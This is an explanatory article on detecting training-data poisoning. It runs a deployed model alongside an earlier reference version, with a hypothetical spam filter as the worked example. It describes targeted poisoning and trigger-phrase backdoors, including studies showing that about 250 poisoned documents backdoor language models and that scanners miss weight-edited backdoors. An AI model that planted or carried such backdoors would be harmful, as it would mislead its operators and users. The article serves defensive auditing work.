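# Auditing a deployed predictive model against an earlier version known to be unpoisoned

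## Comparing a model with its own earlier version

A predictive model is a computer program that takes in a case and returns an estimate or a label, such as how likely a borrower is to default or whether an email is spam. Developers give a training algorithm many past cases, usually with the correct answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Developers then deploy the model, meaning they use it on new cases.

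Conditions change after deployment, so operators retrain the model. They add recent cases to the training data and produce a new version every month, every day or continuously. Some of the recent data comes from outsiders, who can use it to influence the next version. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a model through its training data.

If the operator kept an earlier version of a model, an auditor who suspects poisoning can give today's inputs to both the deployed version (the current model) and the earlier one (the reference model) and study the cases where their outputs differ. The reference model can serve as a clean standard only if it dates from before the onset, the date on which poisoned data first entered training. A paired run feeds each live input to both models and records both outputs, while the operator acts only on the current model's output. Divergence is any measured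 difference between the two sets of outputs. The simplest measure of it is the flip rate, the share of inputs to which the two models give different labels (called churn in the research literature).

Engineers and researchers have published designs for this scheme and tested several of its parts, but nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole thing on a live system.

### The spam filter and its attackers

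A hypothetical mail provider runs a filter that labels 100,000 messages a day as spam or legitimate. Users can report spam that reached their inbox and rescue good mail from the spam folder. Once a month, the provider adds these reports to the training data and retrains the filter. The reports help the filter keep up with new kinds of spam, but an attacker who opens enough accounts can use them to poison the training data.

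NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The attacker does not always choose the labels. In malware detection, for instance, an attacker can submit files to a shared security platform, but antivirus software labels them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, groups poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

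In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to make as many errors as possible on all kinds of input. NIST describes one such attack, which researchers designed against spam filters in 2008. They wrote spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. A filter trained on these messages learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and it sends so much good mail to the spam folder that the filter becomes unusable.

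Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on chosen cases and leaves its other answers unchanged. For example, a seller of counterfeit watches wants to get watch adverts through the invented provider's filter without breaking it. The seller's accounts report these adverts as legitimate, and after the next retraining the filter lets them through. NIST describes a variant that changes the model's answers on a whole group of similar inputs. The number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of the group, so a small group requires few.

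A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Here the attacker might put an odd phrase in the footer of many messages and report them all as legitimate. The filter learns to associate the phrase with good mail and then lets through any message that contains it. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker needs control over both some of the training data and the live input, which must contain the trigger. A backdoor may have no visible effect until a trigger arrives, so a study of live inputs can miss it.

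Some of the most advanced spammer groups have tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge quantities of spam as "not spam", according to Google's own account in *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018). They wanted to move the boundary the filter had learned between good mail and bad. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, and Bursztein does not report that any succeeded. NIST's account of the case dates the attacks to around 2016 and says the attackers sent millions of emails, without mentioning false reports. Bursztein's version deserves more weight because it comes from inside Google.

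NIST discusses the Gmail case alongside an attack on VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files. Attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. In both cases, the attackers created their poison after the model's first release and relied on the operator to keep updating the model. Poison that enters through updates cannot be in a version the operator saved before it arrived, which makes an older version valuable to an auditor.

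### Why both models need the same inputs

Suppose the spam filter labelled 40,000 of its 100,000 messages as spam on a typical day in March, and 36,000 on a typical day in April, after retraining. The filter may have become more lenient, or spammers may have sent less. The two totals are not enough to tell which, because both the filter and the mail changed between March and April.

Now let the provider run the March version on the April mail, where it labels 39,000 messages as spam. Write S(version, month) for the number of messages a day that a version labels as spam in a given month's mail. The fall then splits into two parts:

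S(April version, April) − S(March version, March)
= [S(April version, April) − S(March version, April)] + [S(March version, April) − S(March version, March)]
= (36,000 − 39,000) + (39,000 − 40,000)
= −3,000 − 1,000

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the filter while the mail stays the same, and the second measures the effect of changing the mail while the filter stays the same. The changed filter accounts for 3,000 of the 4,000 missing spam labels, and the changed mail accounts for the other 1,000.

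A paired run also lets the auditor compare the two versions message by message. If they label the same message differently, the cause must be a difference between the versions or in the machinery that serves them. Counting these individual flips also reveals changes that cancel out in the totals. For example, the net fall of 3,000 could come from 5,000 messages that moved from spam to legitimate and 2,000 that moved the other way, for a total of 7,000 flips and a flip rate of 7%.

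"The same input" has to mean everything the model reads. If the filter uses a sender reputation score, and one version gets this morning's score while the other gets last week's, their inputs differ even though the message is identical.

A paired run rules out the mail as the reason two labels on the same message differ, but a change in the mix of mail can still change the flip rate from one day to the next. If the two versions label newsletters differently and twice as many newsletters arrive on Tuesday as on Monday, the flip rate rises on Tuesday although neither version has changed.

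### Four causes of divergence

With the inputs held identical, four causes can still produce a difference between the outputs, and several can act at once.

Honest learning is the difference that the operator wants from an update. Users move a new shop's newsletters out of the spam folder and report a wave of fake parcel notices, and the April version of the filter handles both better than the March version did. Drift is the general name for such changes over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Model Shift Prevention Through Machine Learning* (Gaddam, Jermakyan and Joglekar, 2021), a Visa patent application for a scheme of this kind, gives the example of a classifier of news articles that may have to adjust in an election year.

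Training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting numbers and the order of the training examples, so an operator who trains twice on the same data can get two filters that label borderline messages differently. A difference between versions is benign change if it is caused by learning from unpoisoned data or by the ordinary randomness of retraining.

The third possible cause is a fault in the data pipeline, the software that collects, cleans and delivers data for training and live use. A programming error that reverses the labels on one week's reports can damage a model much as an attacker would. A fault during live use can also change the outputs without changing the model. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a temporary error in one component of the mail-processing pipeline on 24 January 2026 set off a surge of repeated requests that overloaded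 Gmail's spam checks. For 4 hours and 53 minutes, Gmail did not fully classify some incoming mail. While working on the problem, Google's engineers switched off one of the features that analyse messages. If two versions of a filter had been running side by side and giving that feature different weights, the change would have made them diverge. A fault that affects both versions equally may cause no divergence.

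The remaining cause is poisoning, which works much like honest learning during training. The algorithm adjusts the filter to fit the reports, whether they are true or false, so a flip alone doesn't show what caused it. Suppose that of the 7,000 daily flips at the invented provider, 5,000 came from honest learning, 1,700 from chance, 100 from a fault and 200 from the watch seller's false reports. The poisoned flips would be under 3% of all flips. An auditor who looked only at the 7% flip rate would learn almost nothing about them, so most of the work in this kind of audit is separating the causes.

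### What the comparison adds to two common checks

Most operators already measure accuracy on a fixed set of test cases with known answers. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must label accurately before launch. Amazon Web Services advises customers to run new and previous versions on consistent test datasets and look for unexpected drops in particular areas. These tests work well against indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST observes is usually damaging enough to show in standard performance measures. Targeted poisoning is much harder to catch this way.

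For example, the 200 watch adverts a day make up 0.2% of the mail, so a test set of 10,000 messages in the same proportions would contain 20 of them. If the filter used to catch all 20 and now passes all 20, its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, say from 98.5% to 98.3%, and a small improvement on other mail would hide the loss. If the provider put the test set together before the watch campaign began, it may contain none of these adverts, in which case accuracy would not change. The live mail, by contrast, contains all 200 every day. Abseil's *Larger Testing*, a guide to large-scale software tests, likewise ranks production, the live system, as the test environment with the highest fidelity.

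The other common check is to monitor the current model's outputs alone, such as by plotting the daily share of messages it labels as spam. This can reveal a sudden jump, but the share also changes when the mail changes, and label flips in opposite directions cancel out. Two hundred extra watch adverts a day would be hard to notice amid normal daily variation. A patient attacker can also change the filter slightly at each retraining, so that each month looks much like the last. In a comparison with a fixed reference model, these small changes add up.

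Unlike a test set, a paired run does not include the correct answers. When a filter has only two labels, exactly one of the two versions is wrong on every flip, but the auditor cannot tell which from the flip alone. A paired run also does not reveal the messages that both versions get wrong. It does shorten the list of messages to examine from 100,000 a day to 7,000, and the shorter list includes the watch adverts.

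So comparison with an earlier version is best treated as one check among several. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, continuing to monitor the model after deployment and, for some models, benchmarking against other models. The guidance is non-binding and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

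### Where the practice comes from

Lenders and other businesses have long tested a rival model against the one in use. *Adaptive Control*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, calls the existing approach the champion and the rival the challenger. The operator sends a small percentage of live transactions to the challenger and compares results. *Champion/Challenger Model Comparison*, ModelOp's documentation for a commercial product, extends the term to an updated model and a previous version of the same model. In FICO's arrangement, each transaction goes to only one of the two, so differences in results may come partly from differences between the transactions. The purpose also differs from that of a poisoning audit, because the operator wants to know which approach performs better.

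Shadow testing avoids splitting traffic between versions. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes how engineers copy live traffic to the current and next versions of a system and compare the responses, with no effect on users. To guard against poisoning, Bursztein recommends the same arrangement, called a dark launch, in which the newly trained classifier and the previous one run on the same traffic and engineers estimate how much has changed. A paired run uses this set-up too, but the auditor may have to go back much further than the previous version, which may already be poisoned.

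The idea of a trusted baseline comes from regression testing, in which programmers check that a change to software has not broken something that used to work. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) is a well-documented tool for this. Diffy sends each request to three running copies of a service, one with the new code and two with the last code known to be good. The second good copy is used to measure noise. If a response contains a random true-or-false value, the two good copies will match and the new code will differ on about a quarter of requests, and each of these differences would look like a bug. Over many requests, Diffy therefore compares how often the new code differs from the good code with how often the two good copies differ from each other. If the two rates are roughly equal, it ignores the difference.

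The analogy with software is imperfect in two ways. New code is mostly supposed to behave like the old code, so a difference beyond the noise suggests a bug. Some divergence is a good sign in a retrained model, because retraining is meant to change its behavior. An earlier model is also harder to verify as good than earlier code. Engineers can call code good once it has handled requests for a while without trouble, but a model with a targeted flaw or a silent backdoor can look fine for months, so the auditor needs some other reason to trust the reference.

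## Establishing that the reference is clean

A reference model is clean if all of its training data was added before the poisoning began, nobody has altered the model file since it was saved, and its developers did not build it on a poisoned model. Each condition needs its own evidence, and most of that evidence has to exist before anyone suspects an attack.

### Dating the training data

The relevant date for a reference model is its training cut-off, when the newest item entered the training data. The file's save date is a poor guide to the cut-off. The mail provider's March version, for example, may have learned from reports up to the end of January or up to the day before it was saved.

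To prove the cut-off, the provider needs a frozen copy of the training set that records when each item reached its servers. Dates inside the items are unreliable, because a spammer can write any date in an email header. Labels need arrival times too. If a user moves a January message out of the spam folder in April, and the provider rebuilds its "January data" from the live database in May, the rebuilt set will include the April label.

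Records often have gaps, so an operator may only be able to show that nearly all of the data is good. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a strong reason not to accept that as proof that the reference is clean. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The team trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so larger models received more text, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave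 normally otherwise.

The backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They treated a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and the trigger produced rises of more than 200. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it did not protect them. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for a 13-billion-parameter model the poisoned share was

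250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

The team also tested fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The number of poisoned examples needed again barely changed when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250 is specific to these experiments. The backdoors were simple, and the team did not test whether they survive the safety training that a commercial chatbot receives. Poisoning a spam filter might take more items or fewer. But if an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned items, a high percentage of clean data is weak evidence that the reference model is unpoisoned.

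Checking a sample doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the March filter was trained on 10 million reports, including 250 poisoned ones, and the auditor inspects 10,000 at random. The chance that the sample contains no poison is about (1 − 0.001)^250, or 78%. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned report, the auditor would have to inspect about 120,000, and then recognise it. A subtle trigger might be harder to notice than a false "not spam" report on a watch advert.

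### Showing that the file has not changed

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing any part of the file changes the hash. If the provider recorded the hash in March and the file produces the same one today, the file has not changed since March. A match with a hash that an engineer first computed last week rules out only changes made since then. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, likewise argues that a matching hash for a software package does not show whether the bytes were ever the right ones.

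An attacker who can replace both the model and the hash stored beside it can make the two match, so the hash needs protection as well. One protection is a digital signature, in which the signer uses a private key to sign the file and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Another is write-protected storage, which prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a file before a set date. The operator can also give a copy of the hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, which takes almost no effort.

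A signature helps to date a reference only if the auditor can tell when the signature was made. Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing system, issues certificates that last about ten minutes, after which the signer discards the key. A separate timestamp or an entry in a public log then shows that the signature was made in those ten minutes. *No, not RSA-2048*, published in December 2026 by the software security company Chainguard, describes a flaw that let an attacker who had stolen a single login token keep signing new files under the expired certificate indefinitely. Someone who stole a token in March could have signed a poisoned model in November and passed it off as signed in March. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported the flaw. An auditor should check old signatures with the corrected software and look for a second record of the date.

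A signature can also become unreliable after it is made if someone finds a flaw in the mathematics behind it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (Zorz, 2026) reports that neither company has named the affected algorithms.

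Support for P-256, a common type of signing key, is already declining. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, notes that the US National Security Agency left it off a list of acceptable interim choices, and that Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting, from 15 March 2027, website certificates that rely on P-256 authority keys. Neither step proves that P-256 is among the weakened algorithms.

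If attackers learn to forge a type of signature, they could give a new file a signature that looks old. An operator can prepare by checking the existing signature now, signing the same file again with a post-quantum algorithm and asking an outsider to timestamp the result. The new signature proves only that the file existed on the day it was re-signed, so the operator should also keep a record of the check on the original signature.

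### What the signing standards cover

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has led much of the work on signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard format that followed two months later. A model usually consists of several files, so an OMS signature covers a list of all of them, each with its hash. If someone swaps one file, verification fails. Operators can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore.

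NVIDIA uses OMS to sign all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF and Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, have also built a prototype that signs a model automatically during upload. A signature made at upload can't reveal a swap that happened between training and upload, so an operator who wants a trustworthy reference should sign the file as soon as training ends.

A valid signature shows who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since. Google (2023) conceded that signing "cannot answer every question" about a model, and recommended adding SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built. The record is usually a provenance attestation, a signed statement about a file's origin. For software, it can name the exact source code and the automated process that built the file.

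A malicious file can have a valid attestation. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of computer-vision software. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no attestations. The attestations helped investigators tell the two batches apart, but they could not show that the first was safe. A poisoned spam filter would also pass an attestation check, because the provider's own training process did produce it.

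A signature would be most useful to a poisoning audit if it covered the history of the training data. In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and their co-authors still hoped to work with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, to add details such as training-data sources to OMS. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes work towards tamper-proof records of this kind. Operators don't have to wait for a standard field, since an OMS bundle can already include datasets. The mail provider could use the same signature to cover the model and its frozen training set, including arrival times.

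### Why a good test score or a clean scan is weak evidence

An operator who has no records from the time can examine the old model itself instead. Accuracy tests are a poor way to do this, because targeted poisoning and backdoors leave most answers unchanged. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, backdoored models scored about as well on standard language benchmarks as models with no poison in their training data.

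Scanners look for backdoors directly, often by trying to reconstruct a trigger. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, tested three scanners against a backdoor that an attacker adds to a finished image classifier by editing its weights. This attack differs from data poisoning, but it matters here because someone could tamper with a saved reference, or with a model the reference's developers downloaded.

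The researchers scored each scanner by its distinguishing advantage, which is the share of backdoored models it flagged minus the share of clean models it flagged. A perfect scanner scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The average was 0.12 over nine combinations of model type and dataset.

They also proved a more general result. If a certain statistical problem is as hard as experts believe, no efficient program can reliably tell the backdoored models from clean ones, even with full access to the weights. Better scanners may therefore not fix the problem, although the proof doesn't show that every scan of every model must fail, because it concerns image classifiers of a common design and describes what happens as models grow large.

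In some cases, accuracy revealed more than the scanners did. Vision transformers lost less than 1.5 percentage points, but ResNet-18 fell from 94.3% to 85.2% on one dataset. An operator who had recorded the original score would probably have noticed that drop, while an auditor without an earlier score would have nothing to compare.

The proof implies that even a defender who has the original weights, and can see that the deployed ones differ, has no efficient test to tell whether the difference is a backdoor or harmless random variation. An auditor checking a saved reference doesn't need to make that judgement, because the file should not have changed at all. Comparing its hash with one recorded when it was saved will reveal an edit. A scanner alarm is still a good reason to investigate a reference, but a clean scan should add very little confidence.

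### A poisoned ancestor shared by both versions

A hash from March cannot show that the model is clean if it was already poisoned in March. Many developers take a pretrained model (or base model), which somebody else has trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it for their own task. Suppose the mail provider built its filter two years ago by fine-tuning a language model downloaded from a public website. Every monthly version descends from that download.

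Suppose the base model contains a backdoor that makes it label any message with a certain phrase legitimate. When a spammer uses the phrase, both the March and April versions label the message legitimate, so the paired run records no flip, however many such messages arrive.

This depends on the backdoor surviving fine-tuning, and the evidence is mixed. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers on clean data amounting to 1% of the training set. On a dataset of everyday objects and animals, the trigger still worked at least 99% of the time in two of the three model types after 20 passes through the data. On traffic signs, its success rate for ResNet-18 fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. Souly and colleagues found that a language-model backdoor faded slowly with further clean training, at a rate that varied with how they had introduced the poison.

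Partial fading could mislead an auditor in another way. If the reference dated from before that traffic-sign fine-tuning and the current model from after it, the two would disagree on at least 39% of images containing the trigger. An auditor who assumed the reference was right would blame the current model, which had partly recovered.

Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public website for sharing models, describes individuals and small groups who adapt base models and redistribute them, so a downloaded model may have a long chain of ancestors. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2025 conference paper, lists replaced models and poisoned training data among the risks of open models, and notes that attackers have already exploited some of them. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and saved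 models can make coding assistants run an attacker's commands.

To check an ancestor, the auditor needs to know its publisher, exact version, hash and signature, and the same for each model before it. With these, the auditor can confirm that the download is what the publisher released, but not that the publisher's data was clean. Probably nobody can confirm that for a model trained on billions of web pages. The operator could train a second reference from a different base model, which is unlikely to contain the same backdoor, but the deployed model would also disagree with that reference much more often for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

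It is often sensible to claim less. If the March version passes every check except ancestry, the provider can still use it to look for poison that arrived through user reports after March, but should not call it clean without noting that exception.

### Choosing a reference when the onset is unknown

Everything so far assumes that the auditor can tell whether a data cut-off falls before the poisoning began. But an auditor may suspect poisoning without knowing when it started. An older reference is then more likely to be clean, but harder to compare with the current model because more benign change has built up since.

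Suppose the mail provider is sure that poison first entered in one of the last 12 monthly updates, and considers each equally likely. A version from k updates ago is clean if the poison arrived in one of the k updates since then, so the probability that it is clean is k/12. That is about 8% for last month's version, 50% for the version from six months ago, and 100% for the version from a year ago.

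Outside evidence can narrow the range. If the watch seller's accounts all date from September or later, a version with an August cut-off contains none of their reports. A version from before the provider let users report mail can't contain false reports from anyone.

When the evidence can't settle which version is clean, the older one is usually the safer choice. A reference that is too old produces extra flips that take time to investigate, but one that already contains the poison will match the current model on the messages the poison affects, so the auditor gets no warning. An operator who has kept many versions can run an old one and a recent one together, which may also help show when the poisoning began.

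### A checklist for grading the evidence

The weakest row sets the grade for the whole reference.

| Condition | Strong evidence | Partial evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data entered before the onset | A frozen training set with server arrival times, and independent evidence that the attack began later | Dated records with gaps, or an onset estimated from complaints | The file's save date, or a clean random sample of the data |
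| Nobody has altered the file | A signed hash from the day training ended, a copy of it with an outsider, and write-protected storage | A signature from a later date, or an old hash kept beside the model | A hash first computed during the audit, or a clean scan |
| No ancestor contains poison | Training from scratch on the dated data, with no pretrained parts | Verified signatures for every ancestor, from publishers who document their data | An unsigned download, or good benchmark scores |

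## Running both models on the same live inputs

Once the auditor has a reference model, the paired run takes four steps. At the mail provider, where the April filter is the current model and the March filter is the reference, they are:

1. When a message arrives, the provider's software gives it an identifier and saves a copy, along with every other value the filter reads, such as the sender's reputation score.
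2. The software passes the same copy to both filters.
3. The April filter's label alone decides whether the message goes to the inbox. The March filter's label goes only to the log.
4. The log records both labels, the scores behind them, the arrival time, the sender and the hash of each model file.

The times and senders let investigators group the flips later, and the hashes show which versions were running if the provider retrains during an audit. The log should also record failures. If the March filter crashes on very long messages and the software silently skips them, an attacker can keep adverts out of the comparison by making them very long.

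Cloud companies sell tools that help run two models on the same live inputs. In SageMaker AI, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a "production variant" answers every request and a "shadow variant" receives copies. According to AWS's *Shadow tests*, only the production variant's responses go back to the calling application, and the operator can log the shadow variant's responses or discard them. AWS built the tool for testing changes before launch, but an auditor can use the earlier model as the shadow variant.

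The default settings don't suit an audit. AWS's *Create a shadow test* explains that logging both variants' responses is optional, so the auditor has to turn it on. The dashboard compares operational measures, so the auditor also has to count flips from the logs. A test runs for 7 days by default and 30 at most, although AWS's *Shadow variants* shows how to set up a long-running one in code. Each endpoint, the address that receives requests, can have only one shadow variant, so an auditor with two reference models could run the second one later on the logged inputs.

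### How identical inputs come to differ

A filter usually uses features that other software computes from a message, such as the number of links, rather than the raw message. Suppose this software counted every link in March, and engineers changed it in April to count only distinct ones. The count for a newsletter with 40 links to the same page would drop from 40 to 1. If the March filter receives the new count, it may label the newsletter differently from how it would have in March. Google calls this kind of mismatch between training and live use feature skew.

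The usual remedy is to keep the old feature software with the old model and give both versions the same raw messages. A flipped label could then come from either the feature software or the model. To find out which, the auditor can rerun the March filter on the flipped messages with the April features. If its label now matches the April filter's, the change in feature software is enough to explain the flip.

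Engineers may not know that a feature has changed. Almeida, writing for the digital bank Nubank, points out that live models depend on services owned by other teams, which can change or break without notice. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends saving the features when the model uses them, for at least a small fraction of cases. An auditor can check these saved values directly.

A new field causes a different problem. If the April filter also reads whether a sender passed an identity check, the March filter can't use that information. The resulting flips are real differences between the versions, but most will be legitimate improvements. A removed field is worse for the comparison, because the provider must invent a value for the March filter to read. The provider should mark messages with invented values in the log so that the auditor can count their flips separately.

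Comparing the two filters on identical inputs can still miss an attack. Suppose the watch seller corrupts the table of sender reputations so that the seller's domain gets an excellent score. Both filters read the same false score and let the adverts through, so the comparison shows no difference. Google suggests hourly or daily snapshots for tables that change slowly. If the provider kept a snapshot from March, the auditor can run the March filter twice on today's mail, once with the March table and once with the current one, and examine the messages whose label changes. This works only for senders who appear in both tables.

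Small details in the software around a model can also make the inputs differ. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared the same language models on different GPUs. One model's standard template inserted the current date into every prompt. When a round of tests ran past midnight, the prompts no longer matched, and up to 37.6% of the comparisons differed for that reason alone. The log should therefore record the final input, after any template has added to it.

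### Running the reference against itself

Cooper and colleagues still found large differences after fixing the date. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different GPUs use different orders. This can change which token a model chooses when its top two choices are almost tied. The team ran three models on four sets of problems, with each model always choosing the most probable next token. Between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single GPU, 6% to 25% of repeated runs differed in ten of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, because the software had grouped the requests differently, and none differed in the other two.

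A spam filter should be much steadier, because it makes one decision per message while a language model makes hundreds or thousands. If each decision has a probability p of changing, the chance that at least one of L decisions changes is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

If each predicted token has an independent probability p = 0.1% of changing, a 1,000-token text has a 63% chance of changing somewhere, but a single spam label has only a 0.1% chance.

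The provider can measure this noise by running the March filter twice on the same day's mail. Google recommends checking that a model compared with itself shows little or ideally no difference. Twitter's Diffy uses its second copy of the good code in the same way. If 60 of the 100,000 labels differ between the two March runs, the noise is 0.06%, far below the 7% flip rate between versions. If the April filter runs on newer GPUs, the March filter should run once on each type of GPU so that the test includes the effect of the hardware. The test does not include the randomness of training, which would take a second trained model to measure.

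The auditor should compare individual labels, because totals can hide noise. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) reports that when the GPU type or numerical precision changed, a family of language models gave some different answers but kept almost the same overall accuracy.

Rerunning the April filter on the logged inputs is also a useful check on the log. If the results differ from the filter's live labels by more than the noise, the log is probably missing something the live filter read. Exact agreement is realistic only on a fixed set-up. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a checker can demand identical outputs when the model, software and device all stay the same, but that real deployments often mix hardware and software. Cooper and colleagues' own software, which fixes the order of most additions, removed all differences between GPU types in eleven of the twelve combinations and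 left 0.08% in the other.

### How the current model shapes the evidence

A paired run gives both filters the same mail, but the April filter has already influenced that mail. Spammers can test their messages against the live filter and rewrite whatever it blocks. Nobody is writing spam to get past the March filter, so it may catch messages that the April filter misses even if neither is poisoned. Some features also depend on how the live filter sorted earlier mail. For instance, users can't easily open messages that it sent to the spam folder, so a count of opened messages partly reflects that sorting.

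The April filter also affects which messages the provider can later confirm as spam or legitimate. Of the 7,000 daily flips in the earlier example, 5,000 were messages that the March filter would have blocked and the April filter delivered. Users see these and can report mistakes. The other 2,000 went to the spam folder, where few people will look. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Tests on approved applicants therefore misrepresent a lending model's accuracy for all applicants.

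The distortion can be severe. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) constructs a simple case, restated here as a lending example. Every applicant would repay, but a lender accepts only the 10% who have a certain trait. The best model trained on everyone's outcomes would give the trait no weight, but the model that looks best when trained only on accepted applicants gives it as much weight as the settings allow. The applicants do not react to the model, so the missing outcomes cause the whole error.

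An auditor can disclose the gap by reporting a range. Suppose careful checks show that the April filter was right about 4,400 of the 5,000 messages it delivered, and nobody has checked the other 2,000 flips. The filter was then right on between 4,400 and 6,400 of the 7,000 flips, or 63% to 91%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies the same reasoning to rare, large losses and calculates which further outcomes would narrow the range most for their cost.

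One way to collect the missing outcomes is to let some mail through unfiltered. Google suggests doing this with 1% of traffic, which would reduce the share of spam blocked from 75% to no less than 74%. It considers the method less practical for a filter that blocks 95% or more, but says a much smaller sample is still enough to measure performance, and 10,000 examples give quite an accurate estimate. Alternatively, trained staff could label a random sample of the flipped messages in the spam folder, which avoids delivering dangerous mail.

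Staff labels are also more trustworthy than user reports, because an attacker may have written some of the reports. An auditor who relied on the watch seller's false reports would count the April filter as right about all 200 adverts and the March filter as wrong.

These problems make a paired run a poor way to decide which filter is better overall. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, goes further and describes such an evaluation as impossible for products with a feedback loop, such as recommender systems, because users never interact with the shadow model's predictions. The flips are still useful for a poisoning audit, which has to find where the two versions disagree on today's mail.

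### The design in Visa's patent application

The Visa patent application by Gaddam and colleagues, filed in August 2018 and published in July 2021, describes automating the whole process, from comparing models to blocking suspects. TREA's list of one inventor's patents, *Pushkar Joglekar*, shows it as a published application, not a granted patent.

The main example is a social network's classifier of real and fake news, which uses its own labels as training data. An attacker submits articles that are mostly true but contain a few falsehoods. The classifier labels them real and trains on them, which slightly moves its boundary between real and fake. The attacker then submits articles with more and more falsehoods until the classifier can no longer tell real news from fake.

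The computer keeps a store of dated earlier models. When it checks a batch of articles from one source, it takes a random sample of these models, such as 10 of the 100 made over a year, or one from each month. Each old model labels the batch, and the computer combines their answers by majority vote or by averaging. The error is the number of articles on which the combined answer differs from the current model's label. Suppose the batch contains five articles. The current model labels only the last one fake, while most of the old models label the last three fake. The labels differ on the third and fourth articles, so the error is 2.

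If the error exceeds a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of past errors, the computer treats the source as malicious. It can cancel the source's access key or block its internet address. It also retrains the current model on the old models' labels.

Sampling from a whole year helps against slow poisoning, but a majority vote works only while most of the sampled models are clean. With one model from each of the last 12 months, an attack that began three months ago affects at most three votes. If it began eight months ago, up to eight of the twelve models could be poisoned, and they could outvote the clean ones. The application doesn't require the operator to show that any stored model is clean, so a single reference model with good evidence that it is clean is safer than a vote among unchecked models.

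The design's main weakness is that, in some versions, the computer labels a source malicious simply because the model has shifted. But according to the application, a shift can be desirable when the news changes, so an honest outlet that covers a new subject could lose its access. Another version checks whether the source's earlier data also caused a shift, but an honest outlet that keeps covering new subjects would fail that test too.

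At the mail provider, only 200 of the 7,000 daily flips came from poisoning. If the provider blocked the sender of every flipped message, 97% of those messages would be innocent. An attacker could also get a competitor blocked by submitting false reports that make the competitor's newsletters flip. The application includes no experiment measuring how often such mistakes happen. A flip should start an investigation, and a person should decide whether to block anyone.

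### Who should hold the reference and the logs

In Visa's design, the same computer trains the current model and manages the earlier ones, which it can change or delete. Anyone who took control of that computer could replace the old models with poisoned copies, and the comparison would not reveal the poisoning.

The mail provider should give the March filter to a team that does not train or operate the live filter. If it suspects an insider, it should use an outside auditor. Whoever holds the March filter should run it on their own machines and check its file hash before each audit. The live system only needs to send them copies of the inputs and the April filter's outputs.

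Cloud permissions can undermine this separation. AWS tells operators to choose a role with full SageMaker access when they set up a shadow test in the console. Someone with that role could probably change the models as well as compare them, so the reference model should be kept in a separate account.

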